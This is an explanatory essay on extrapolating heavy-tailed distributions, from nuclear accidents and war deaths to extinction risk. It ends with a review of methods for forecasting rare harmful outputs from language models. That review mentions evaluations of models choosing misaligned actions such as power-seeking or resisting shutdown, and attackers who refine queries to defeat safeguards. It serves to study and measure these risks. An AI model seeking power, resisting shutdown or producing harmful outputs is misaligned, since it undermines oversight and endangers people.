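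They looked for dragon-kings in both radiation releases and costs. Four accidents cluster at the top of the radiation scale: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. A model with a separate group for these accidents fits better than a single power law (p = 0.04). Wheatley and Sornette give p = 0.01 for the same 15 largest releases and parameter estimates.

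This evidence is weaker than either figure suggests. The two-group model has four parameters for 15 accidents, and in simulations with that many accidents it gave false positives 16 percent of the time instead of the intended 10. The test based on gaps gives p = 0.13 for the same releases. For accident costs, the gap test gives the lower p-value, 0.05, while the two-group test gives 0.18 or 0.96, depending on how many accidents the analysis includes. Wheatley and Sornette reply that the two-group test suits clustered outliers and the gap test suits scattered ones. That is true, but choosing the test after seeing the pattern produces significant results too often.

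Three Mile Island is also a doubtful member of a group of runaway disasters. It ranks above Fukushima on the radiation scale, but it cost about one-sixtieth as much and mostly released gases such as xenon, which dispersed without detectable harm to health.

To estimate the chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima, at about $170 billion, Wheatley and colleagues gave the tail a heavier upper part. Five of the 59 accidents since 1980 cost more than $1.1 billion, and for these they estimated a = 0.4. The yearly chance is then

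1.16 × (5/59) × (170/1.1)^(−0.4) = 0.013

which is a return period of about 76 years, close to the 75 they report. The ordinary power law gives about 125. The exponent of 0.4 comes from five accidents and has a standard error of 0.19, which alone stretches the return period from about 30 to 200 years. They acknowledge "tremendous estimation uncertainty".

The preprint gave a 50 percent chance of another such accident within 50 years. When Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) published the study in *Risk Analysis*, they changed the 50 years to a range of 60 to 150 years. The data also depended heavily on the cost estimates for individual accidents. In the preprint, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost about 2.4 times as much as all the other accidents combined, and in the published version nearly five times as much.

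Critics of the statistical approach argue that every reactor is different and that the industry learns from each accident. After Three Mile Island, for example, operators began training on full-scale simulators of their own control rooms. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns even though their customers also learn. Their data partly support the critics, since both the accident rate and the distribution of costs have changed, and they say it is too early to measure the effect of reforms since Fukushima. Pooling reactors enlarges the sample, but the resulting fleet average may be badly wrong for a new design.

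Many estimates built up from a plant's possible faults consider only faults that begin inside the plant, which would exclude a tsunami. A letter in Inference, an online science review, compares one such estimate with experience. A 1975 American study predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, while the world had five damaged cores in 16,097 reactor-years to the end of 2014. If Fukushima's three cores count as one accident, there were three accidents where the study implied 0.8, and the chance of at least three at the predicted rate is 5 percent. Excluding Chernobyl, whose design the study did not cover, leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two is 19 percent. The count suggests that the study was too optimistic but does not establish it.

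### From physical size to deaths

The better results for rain do not carry over to the number of people it kills. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, fitted power laws to disaster deaths from 1900 to 2013. In the notation used here, a was 0.65 for storms and 0.51 for earthquakes. The average ξ for daily rainfall, 0.11, corresponds to an a of about 9. Far out in the tail, 22 percent of storms that reach a given death toll would reach ten times that toll, whereas about 1 in 600 million daily rainfalls that reach a given amount would reach ten times that amount.

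Similar storms differ in death toll mostly because of where the rain falls, how people live there and whether they receive a warning. A storm that would kill nobody over open sea may kill thousands on a crowded hillside. A long rainfall record can therefore give a good estimate of the next extreme storm but be little help in estimating its death toll. Distributions fitted to death tolls reflect these influences only as they were in the past, and Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's data show that average yearly disaster deaths fell over the period.

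## From large disasters to the death of most of humanity

If a power law with an exponent below 1 continues up to the world's population, most of the deaths it predicts come from disasters that kill a large share of humanity. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson based an argument about extinction on this point.

He collected published exponents for many kinds of disaster. The tail exponent a is 1.4 for deaths in both terrorist attacks and tornadoes, 1.35 for floods, 0.58 for hurricanes, and 0.41 for both earthquakes and wars. The figure for wars comes from a 2003 study by the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman and implies an even heavier tail than Clauset's 0.53.

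Disasters with 2 to 4 million deaths are twice as deadly as those with 1 to 2 million but 2^a times rarer, so their expected number of deaths is 2^(1 − a) times as large, which is 1.5 times for wars and 0.76 times for terrorism. Suppose that the law holds up to the world's population and that any stronger disaster kills everyone. For a below 1, disasters that kill at least a fraction r of humanity then account for this share of all expected deaths:

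1 − a × r^(1 − a)

In Hanson's power-law extrapolation, wars that kill at least a tenth of humanity account for 90 percent of expected deaths from war, and wars that kill everyone account for 59 percent. Terrorist attacks that kill a tenth of humanity account for less than 0.1 percent of expected deaths from terrorism. Hanson concludes that anyone willing to spend money on preventing small wars and earthquakes should spend far more on preventing enormous ones. He warns that the power-law exponents are known only within the range of the data, and he uses the power law as a reference case.

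### A hard or a soft cutoff

To extend his estimates from large disasters to extinction, Hanson needed a rule for how the size of the population limits deaths. The simplest rule sets deaths to the smaller of the world's population and the number the disaster would kill if the population were unlimited (the paper prints "max", but the argument only works with the minimum). Under this rule, the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone is roughly 1 in 1,000.

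The hard cutoff cannot be right for every disaster. Hanson notes that earthquake deaths have the same exponent as war deaths and are a third as frequent. A hard cutoff would therefore imply that an earthquake kills all of humanity about once every 3,000 years, but no earthquake can destroy houses on every continent.

His alternative is a soft cutoff:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

A disaster with S equal to T now kills half of humanity, and one nine times as strong kills 90 percent. From there, each tenfold reduction in the number of survivors requires a disaster about ten times stronger. This describes a world where people differ greatly in their ability to survive, because of where they live, what they have stored or how healthy they are. The probability under the soft cutoff equals the probability under the hard cutoff multiplied by (share of humanity surviving)^a. The table applies this to wars, using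 the 2007 population.

| War kills at least | Probability under the soft cutoff, as a share of the hard one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 15% |
| all but 100 people | 0.06% |

The two rules give chances of extinction that differ by a factor of about 1,600, but even a perfect record of wars that killed up to a tenth of humanity could hardly distinguish them. Hanson assumes that humanity needs about 100 survivors living near each other to avoid extinction, since groups of about seventy seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. He puts the yearly chance of fewer than 100 survivors at 1 in 500,000. Starting from exactly 1 in 1,000, his formula gives 1 in 1.6 million, so he probably read his figures off a graph and rounded them.

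He also separates deaths caused directly by a disaster from those caused by the social collapse that follows. Electricity, food, transport and medicine depend on one another, and people who expect no future dealings with each other have less reason to cooperate. In his example, only one in fifty of the disaster's survivors also survives the collapse. The exponents tend to be lower for deaths than for energy or economic damage, which he takes as a hint of collapse. But a storm's death toll also depends on where it lands, so this is weak evidence.

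The choice of cutoff matters for policy because refuges could decide whether humanity survives if the cutoff is soft. They would be of little use if it is hard, since a disaster would then almost never leave humanity close to the borderline. Hanson calculates correctly that halving the number of survivors needed would cut the extinction risk by about 25 percent. He also writes that reducing the number from 1,000 to 10 would be like making disasters fifty times rarer, but the same exponent gives a factor of only 6.6.

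### Biological attacks and biological war

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used the same exponent for wars to estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons. They call their method "naive power law extrapolation". For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons they use an exponent of 0.5 and assume one attack a year. For war they assume one new war every two years, and that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars with more than 5 billion deaths. In both cases they assume that a tenth of the events that kill more than 5 billion people eventually lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society. The yearly risks are

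attacks: 1 × (5 billion)^(−0.5) × 0.1 = 1.4 in a million

wars: 0.5 × (5 billion)^(−0.41) × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 in a million

Both formulas start the power law at one death, which fits neither set of data. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Counting one deadly attack in 42 years instead of one a year lowers the bioterrorism estimate by a factor of about 40. The war data include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and starting the power law there raises the war estimate by a factor of 17, to about 9 in a million. This also explains why Hanson's probability of a war that kills everyone is about 19 times Millett and Snyder-Beattie's probability of one that kills 5 billion, although both use the same exponent.

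The exponent for attacks is also doubtful. Millett and Snyder-Beattie illustrate it with attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo that caused more than 1,000 casualties, nearly all injuries, so the exponent seems to cover injuries as well as deaths. Clauset and Woodard's exponent of 1.4, for deaths in terrorist attacks of all kinds, would make an attack with 5 billion deaths about 500 million times less likely than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's exponent does. But Clauset and Woodard's data consist mostly of bombings and shootings, which cannot spread from person to person, so the true probability for biological attacks could be much higher than their exponent implies.

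Millett and Snyder-Beattie present their results only as rough orders of magnitude and add two other estimates. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 4,600 a year. A calculation based on laboratory research gave an annual risk between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million. It assumes that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would threaten humanity's existence, a figure Millett and Snyder-Beattie call somewhat arbitrary.

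Millett and Snyder-Beattie suppose that $250 billion of health measures would reduce the extinction risk by 1 percent over a century, and that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with 10 billion people. Under the power-law estimates, each year of life saved would then cost $18 to $50, compared with at least $250,000 for reducing smaller biological threats. Discounting benefits to future generations at 5 percent a year raises the cost to between $190,000 and $500,000.

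In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises both parts of this calculation. He argues that the estimates have little credible support, and that even the highest published power-law estimate is orders of magnitude below that of Toby Ord, another philosopher. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic by 2100 at 1 in 30, while the two power-law estimates together give about 1 in 6,500 over eighty years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie could reply that they deliberately left advances in biotechnology, which they consider the main source of future risk, out of their models. That would explain the gap with Ord's figure, but a record without those advances cannot be evidence for his figure either.

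*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) argues that calculations of the value of preventing extinction often ignore background risk, the chance that something else ends humanity later. At a constant background risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, humanity's expected future would be about 100,000 years, and preventing extinction now would save about a sixteenth as much life. A defender could reply that the risk may fall, and that even a modest chance of a long and safe future keeps the expected value high. Neither argument changes the probability of extinction.

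### How bad could a war get?

Researchers on the Effective Altruism Forum have published higher estimates for wars of all kinds. Stephen Clare put the chance of a war that causes human extinction by 2100 at about 1 percent. He multiplied the historical rate of wars by Braumoeller's estimate that 3 in 10,000 wars would kill 8 billion people, and allowed for the possibility that war has become less dangerous since 1945.

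Clare and Rani Martin then looked for evidence that the power law continues that far. They found seven works that fit a power law to war deaths, but only two of them compared it with other curves. The political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky had argued that enormous wars are rarer than a power law predicts, because public opposition grows as more people join the fighting and because huge wars become too complex to manage. Clare and Martin did not find either explanation fully convincing, and saw no technological reason why wars must stop short of extinction. Even without a technological limit, the exponent might not stay the same up to 8 billion deaths.

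Grilo, in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, tested how much the choice of distribution matters. He took the number of soldiers who died in war each year from 1816 to 2014, doubled it to allow for civilian deaths, and divided by the world's population. He then fitted 111 types of distribution from a software library to the logarithms of the highest tenth of these values. He later repeated this with the Conflict Catalog, which covers 1400 to 2000. Its compiler, Peter Brecke, guessed that it captures only 3 to 5 percent of war deaths around 1400 but 90 percent by 1900, and Grilo corrected the yearly totals accordingly.

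| Data | Curve | Yearly chance that war kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–2014 | Pareto | 1 in 8,200 |
| 1816–2014 | GPD | 0 |
| 1816–2014 | median of the 100 best fits | 1 in 16 trillion |
| 1816–2014 | mean of the 100 best fits | 1 in 760 |
| 1400–2000 | Pareto | practically 0 |
| 1400–2000 | GPD | 1 in 2,900 |
| 1400–2000 | power law, 32 deadliest years | 1 in 110 billion |

The Pareto gives the higher risk in the first data set and the GPD in the second. Theory does not explain this reversal. In the first data set, the GPD is fitted to the logarithms of the death rates, so it is not the curve that extreme value theory predicts for the rates themselves. In the second, the Pareto falls by a factor of more than 10 trillion between a 1 percent and a 10 percent loss of population, far faster than a pure power law would. The software evidently allowed the curve to shift sideways, which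 turns a Pareto into a GPD with a positive ξ, so the two fits come from essentially the same family and should not disagree this much.

Goodness of fit did not help Grilo choose among the curves. About a hundred of them explained at least 99.7 percent of the variation, but their extinction risks ranged from zero to several percent a year. The highest tenth of 199 years is only 20 values, and Grilo compared each curve with a histogram of four or five bars, about the square root of 20. Clauset, who commented on a draft, called the calculations "fun" but said "they are not science", and pointed out that explaining much of the variation does not indicate a good fit to heavy-tailed data.

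For the longer record, Grilo put most weight on power laws fitted to the deadliest years. His estimate of the yearly risk was about 1 in 8,000 when he used nearly half of all years, but it fell to 1 in 110 billion as he raised the threshold to include only the top 32. He considered 32 years a large enough sample, but after his correction the deadliest years came from the first half of the seventeenth century, mainly from the Thirty Years' War. Years of the same war are not independent and tend to have similar death tolls, which makes the tail look steep. The top 32 years may therefore contain little more information than a few wars do.

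In the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Ryan Greenblatt argued for averaging the curves with the mean instead of the median. Grilo preferred the median because a few extreme curves dominate the mean. If exactly one of the curves is right, the overall chance is the mean of their estimates, weighted by how likely each curve is to be right, which supports Greenblatt's view. But curves don't deserve equal weight just because they are all in a software library. So neither the median, 1 in 16 trillion, nor the mean, 1 in 760, reasonably summarises the record.

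### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

Estimates for a loss of a tenth of humanity are on firmer ground, because they stay closer to events that have happened. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and looked for events that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade. He found 11 since 1500, or about 0.02 a year. The chance that such an event kills at least a fraction r was roughly proportional to 1/r, a power law with a = 1. The yearly rate is then

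0.0002 / r

For a 10 percent loss this is 0.002 a year, which gives a 5 percent chance in 25 years.

The estimate still depends on the exponent, because at this rate we would expect only about one 10 percent loss since 1500, too few to measure the rate directly. Steinhardt's full list, which includes earlier centuries, has 17 events that meet the 1 percent standard. An exponent estimated from 17 events has a standard error of about 0.24, and an error of that size would lower the chance over 25 years to about 3 percent or raise it to about 8 percent. For losses of 0.1 percent, he found 0.08 events a year, whereas the formula predicts 0.2. The difference may arise because historians missed smaller events, or because the true curve is lognormal, which would make a 10 percent loss rarer than the formula implies.

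The rate may also have changed. Eight of the 17 events were famines, and the last famine on this scale ended in 1961. Steinhardt found markedly fewer catastrophes of all kinds since about 1960, though several decades with few catastrophes are weak evidence of a change when such events happen about twice a century.

Steinhardt did not extend the formula to the death of everyone. Doing so would give a probability of 0.0002 a year, or 1 in 5,000, and at that rate a species would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 50,000 years. Homo sapiens has lasted at least four times as long. Either the power law stops holding before it reaches extinction, or the rate was far lower when people lived in scattered groups between which wars and diseases could not easily spread. Humanity's survival is imperfect evidence, since nobody could have observed our extinction, and it is of little use for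 estimating the risk from weapons invented in the past century.

### The last tenth

After a disaster that kills 90 percent of humanity, about 800 million people remain. Reducing them to fewer than 100 would take almost seven more tenfold reductions. *Extinction of the human species* notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Whatever killed the first 90 percent may not be able to do this.

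A war would probably stop before the last tenth of humanity died, for lack of armies, supplies and governments. An epidemic leaves behind mostly people who are isolated or resistant. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that European diseases and their consequences reduced the Massachusett people of North America by 86 percent, the Quiripi-Unquachog by 95 percent and the Western Abenaki by 98 percent. These are among the worst population collapses known, and they happened when several diseases arrived at once among people with no immunity. A worldwide loss of 98 percent would still leave 160 million people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also note that disease is known to have driven only one mammal species extinct, a rat on Christmas Island.

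A second disaster could kill people who survived the first. Historians link the Black Death to earlier famines that had weakened Europe's population, and a nuclear war could ruin harvests far from any battlefield. Someone might also design a weapon to kill the last survivors. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, though Thorstad disputes that this was the cult's aim. These possibilities are reasons to take extinction seriously, but a power law fitted to past wars does not measure any of them.

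Every extrapolation nevertheless contains an assumption about the last tenth. The table compares four.

| Rule | Chance that a disaster that kills 90% leaves fewer than 100 people |
|---|---|
| Hanson's hard cutoff, a = 0.41 | 96% |
| Cirillo and Taleb's dual distribution | 27% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 10% (assumed, for extinction after 5 billion deaths) |
| Hanson's soft cutoff, a = 0.41 | 0.15% |

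Grilo suspects that people choose figures such as 10 percent because everyday probabilities usually lie between 1 and 99 percent, even though the true value could be many orders of magnitude lower. He also found that for the extinction risk to be as high as the Pareto distribution implies, 1 in 8,200 a year, a war that kills a tenth of humanity in a year would need at least a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. In the discussion, Clare found this framing persuasive and accepted that his estimate might be about ten times too high. Grilo replied with forecasts from the website Metaculus, which gave a 5 percent chance that a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would kill 95 percent, and a 10 percent chance for a biological one. He added that even a 95 percent loss would be far from extinction.

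### A starting estimate

Grilo called his estimate of the risk, 1 in 16 trillion, a prior, meaning a starting estimate that should be revised using evidence about weapons, food supplies and social collapse. This is a sensible use for a fitted tail. A planner who knows only that one war in a few hundred has killed more than 50 million people has some reason to think a war with a billion deaths is rare, and can adjust the estimate after studying nuclear arsenals.

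Clare objected that raising such a small starting estimate to any level he found reasonable would require enormously strong evidence. Greenblatt made a similar point about asteroids, which have killed very few people in the past two centuries. A tail fitted to those deaths would imply that an impact killing a billion people is practically impossible, although craters show that large enough asteroids do hit the Earth. Either evidence about mechanisms often justifies enormous changes to the starting estimate, or the fitted tail is a bad starting point. Grilo replied that wars are better suited to extrapolation. By his estimate, the deadliest year of war since 1816 killed about 0.3 percent of humanity, so deaths would have had to be about 300 times higher to cause extinction. For the deadliest year of asteroid impacts, they would have had to be at least 10 million times higher.

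A factor of 300 is still large enough that the choice of curve determines how much evidence the planner needs. Suppose a thorough study of weapons and food supplies would justify estimating the yearly extinction risk at 1 in a million. A planner who starts from the Pareto's 1 in 8,200 needs evidence that lowers the odds by a factor of about 120, while one who starts from the median needs evidence that raises them by a factor of 16 million. No study can raise the GPD's estimate of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero.

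People who agree on the rate of very large disasters can still disagree widely about the chance of extinction. With Steinhardt's rate of 0.002 a year for the loss of a tenth of humanity and his exponent of 1, Hanson's hard cutoff gives extinction a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year, while his soft cutoff gives about 1 in 360 billion. A longer list of past catastrophes would barely help to choose between these figures. Studies of how isolated communities feed themselves, or of how many people would survive a given pathogen, could help more.

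## Estimating rare failures of a language model from many samples

The developer of a language model can collect more data by asking it the same question thousands of times, whereas historians cannot rerun the past to observe more wars. A language model is a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time. It usually picks each one at random from the likely options, so its answers to a question vary. A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 tries.

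Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, while users may send it billions a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard approach as sampling answers and counting the harmful ones. If harmful answers are much rarer than one in the number sampled, the count will probably be zero. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), even OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour will be, loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

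### The riskiest of n queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the per-query risk, p, the chance that one answer to a given query contains a specified harmful output. Much of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest p.

Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose risk is at most τ. A query drawn at random has probability F(τ) of staying within that limit. If n queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that all of them do is F(τ) multiplied by itself n times, so

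P(at least one of n queries has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

When the exceedance probability S(τ) = 1 − F(τ) is small, this is almost exactly 1 − exp(−n × S(τ)). That is the formula for the probability of a new record, with the number of queries n in place of λT.

A deployment can also produce harm without any very risky query. If each query receives one answer, the chance of at least one harmful output is

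1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A million queries with a risk of one in a million each give a 63 percent chance.

### Extending the line from ten test queries

The test sample supplies F(τ) directly, but only up to the highest risk in the sample. Above that, F(τ) is 1 and the formula gives zero. To go further, Jones and colleagues convert each risk to a score, −ln(−ln p), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Like Cirillo and Taleb's dual distribution, this keeps the extrapolation below the ceiling, here a risk of 1. They then assume that the scores have an exponential tail (ξ = 0), so that for high scores s

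ln P(score > s) = A − B × s

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of risk, S(τ) is proportional to (−ln τ)^B.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest risk is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth-highest is 1 in a million. Asking each query once would almost certainly produce no harmful output. The line through these two points has B = 5.68 and gives the following forecasts.

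| Queries (n) | Risk that one query in n exceeds | Chance that at least one query has a risk above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 4% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 32% |
| 10 million | 16% | 98% |

With only ten scores, the standard error of B is at least 32 percent. An error of that size changes the estimated share of queries above 10 percent by a factor of about 25 in either direction. The estimated 32 percent chance for a million queries could therefore be 1.5 percent or nearly 100 percent. The planner also had only ten observations, but the developer could easily collect more.

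Jones and colleagues defend setting ξ = 0 by analogy with the way language models improve during training, which is a weak reason to expect an exponential tail. The same assumption made the Lake Managua flood look so improbable.

### Forecasts checked against larger samples

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on the company's Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, another model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers usually measured a query's risk as the probability that Claude would respond with one particular harmful sentence. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could calculate this probability without sampling any answers. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared its forecast with the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

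They also tested for misaligned actions, choices that conflict with what the developer intends, such as seeking power or resisting a shutdown. They varied the standing instructions that assign a model its role, and measured how often it chose the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors, so "6 times" means a typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of six. The rival method fits a bell curve to all the scores.

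| Quantity forecast | Error, line through the highest scores | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of the harmful sentence | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a given risk of a revealing keyword | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in up to 500,000 queries | 19 times | 330 times |
| Highest risk of a misaligned answer | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
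| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned answer | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The bell curve's errors are larger because it is fitted to the whole test set, so ordinary queries largely determine its tail. Its limiting ξ is zero too, so the errors don't come from belonging to the wrong class. More test data barely helped the bell curve, whereas raising the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the line's error in the first row from a factor of about 105 to 22.

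The errors in the fourth row are small partly because the test included easy cases, in which some instructions already made the model favour the misaligned answer. Without those cases, the factors are about 1.5 and 1.9. When Jones and colleagues averaged over ten questions at a time, the bell curve had a slightly smaller absolute error than the line.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86 percent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Only one such split fits into 100,000 queries, so this percentage seems to rest on at most 76 forecasts, one for each combination of topic and model. Across all test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If these are the same forecasts as in the first row of the table, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of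 at least 2,500 on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those based on the bell curve. A developer would probably prefer forecasts that are too high, because one that is too low gives false reassurance.

The probability of one sentence is a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained the keyword. Forecasts of the highest risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 from assuming that the highest risk in the test would remain the highest. The forecast predicted three out of four cases in which the risk first passed 50 percent in the larger sample. This is encouraging, but a developer would also need to know how often it wrongly predicts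 that the risk will pass 50 percent.

None of these tests extends further than about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six, and nobody has checked whether the line on the logarithmic plot stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues nevertheless expect a forecast for billions of queries to need only slightly more extrapolation on that plot.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

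Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied the risk of individual queries by putting 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and sampling 10,000 answers to each request. When a single answer was built from the most likely word at each step, it was harmful for 1.6 percent of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 percent of those to Olmo-3-7B. Among the 10,000 sampled answers, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of requests to Llama and 18 percent of those to Olmo.

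Another model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many samples, even a very accurate judge can produce misleading results. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of requests even if none were harmful. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that this judge wrongly flags answers less often than that, at least for Olmo.

Sampling on this scale takes a lot of computation and is still imprecise. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 imply a risk of 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.18 percent. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model in which harmful ones are common, then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The average of these weights,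 with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's risk. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough for risks of about 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would have only a 5 percent chance of including even one failure that rare.

Importance sampling was already in use for rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares it with extrapolation from a small model's internal activity. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies other methods from rare-event statistics and describes the field as still at an early stage.

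Angell and colleagues also tested forecasts for unseen queries. They had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that kept the meaning. The rewordings were not designed to get around safeguards. They estimated the risk of all 7,725 rewordings and randomly assigned 30 percent to a test set and the rest to a simulated deployment. The formula 1 − F(τ)^n, with F taken directly from the test set, closely matched the deployment risks.

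This confirms the formula more than it tests extrapolation. Angell and colleagues did not fit a tail, and the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The split also almost certainly put rewordings of every request in both sets, so the "unseen" queries closely resembled ones in the test set. A deployment set containing new kinds of request would be a harder test.

### When the forecast is too low

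Some of those rewordings changed a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, and one raised an estimate from zero to 14 percent. The tail therefore depends heavily on who writes the queries. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect the variety of prompts in their data set more than the variety of the model's answers. If so, a line fitted to queries written by one model may not describe the queries that people send.

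Tests on real prompts support this concern. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied Jones and colleagues' method to chatbot users' prompts that the data set marked as toxic. They defined the risk as the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest risk among 2,050 other prompts by a factor of about 60.

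Their analysis separates two assumptions. The tail must stay straight all the way to deployment scale, and the test must include the kinds of query that will turn out to be riskiest. The second assumption can fail even when the test queries are a random sample, which is the same problem as with the two kinds of accident discussed earlier. If one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that usually defeats the model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts has a 99 percent chance of including none, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred.

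Schwarzer and Niekum also found a bias in the other direction. The usual way of plotting the highest test scores makes the line slightly too steep on average, which may explain why most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail is easier to extrapolate. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared error on new tasks by factors of 14 to 60.

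Larger samples help expose false patterns. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) fitted GPDs to a program's toxicity scores, from 0 to 1, for answers from four open models. With 2,000 prompts and 100 scores above the threshold, disturbing one model's input seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, and the fits passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The raw scores also gave ξ around 1, which implies a heavy tail, but scores that cannot exceed 1 cannot have a heavy tail. After Zhou transformed the scores to remove this limit, ξ was between −0.18 and 0. This is close to the exponential tail (ξ = 0) that Jones and colleagues assume, though they use a different measure and transformation.

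### A defined output under a fixed distribution of queries

If its assumptions hold, such a forecast estimates how often a particular model will produce one defined kind of output over a given number of queries from a particular source. A developer can use it to judge whether a failure that never appeared in testing is likely to appear in the first month of deployment.

Jones and colleagues assumed adversaries who do not adapt, but someone trying to misuse a model can keep the query that came closest to working and improve it, rather than drawing queries at random. Attackers can also share what they find and send the same query repeatedly. A query with a 10 percent chance of producing the harmful output has a 99.5 percent chance of producing it at least once in 50 attempts. The formula for independent queries does not account for this repetition.

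A new version of the model has a new tail, so the developer has to measure the risks again. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment from incoming queries, which would also help detect gradual changes in what users ask. It would help less against a sudden change, such as a new method of attack.

Both main studies scored text or multiple-choice answers. A model that can run programs, send messages or use other tools may take hundreds of steps, and the result of each step affects the situation at the next, so these situations are not independent draws from a fixed list. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering, and say that longer conversations would require a simulated user. They also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judge fails to recognise, which would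 then be missing from both the test and the forecast.

The forecast also leaves out how much damage an output does. Useless instructions for a weapon and instructions that help someone kill thousands can both count as one harmful output. A query's risk is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, but the number of deaths that follow from an answer can range from zero to millions. To estimate the probability of a disaster from the frequency of harmful outputs, a developer would also need the distribution of damage per output, which repeated sampling from the model does not provide.

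## Whether a fitted tail can support a probability of AI-caused catastrophe

An analyst who needs a distribution of the damage from AI failures could borrow one from past disasters of other kinds, fit one to recorded AI incidents, or derive one from a theory of how AI systems fail.

### Borrowing the curve of past disasters

Past disasters can suggest how likely an AI incident is to grow very large, but not how often AI incidents happen. Catastrophes since 1500 have a tail exponent of about 1, so if AI catastrophes follow the same curve, one in ten of those that kill at least 1 percent of humanity would kill at least 10 percent. Turning that fraction into an annual probability requires knowing how often AI kills at least 1 percent of humanity, and the record can't provide that rate because it has never happened. The estimate of 0.002 a year for losing a tenth of humanity is based on wars,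 famines and epidemics, so it doesn't measure the risk from AI.

The borrowed probability also depends on which disasters AI incidents resemble. The table uses five exponents from earlier sections and assumes a pure power law from 10 deaths upward, which is cruder than the original fits.

| Curve borrowed from | a | Chance that an incident with over 10 deaths kills over a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 1 in 160 billion |
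| Floods | 1.35 | 1 in 63 billion |
| Catastrophes since 1500 | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
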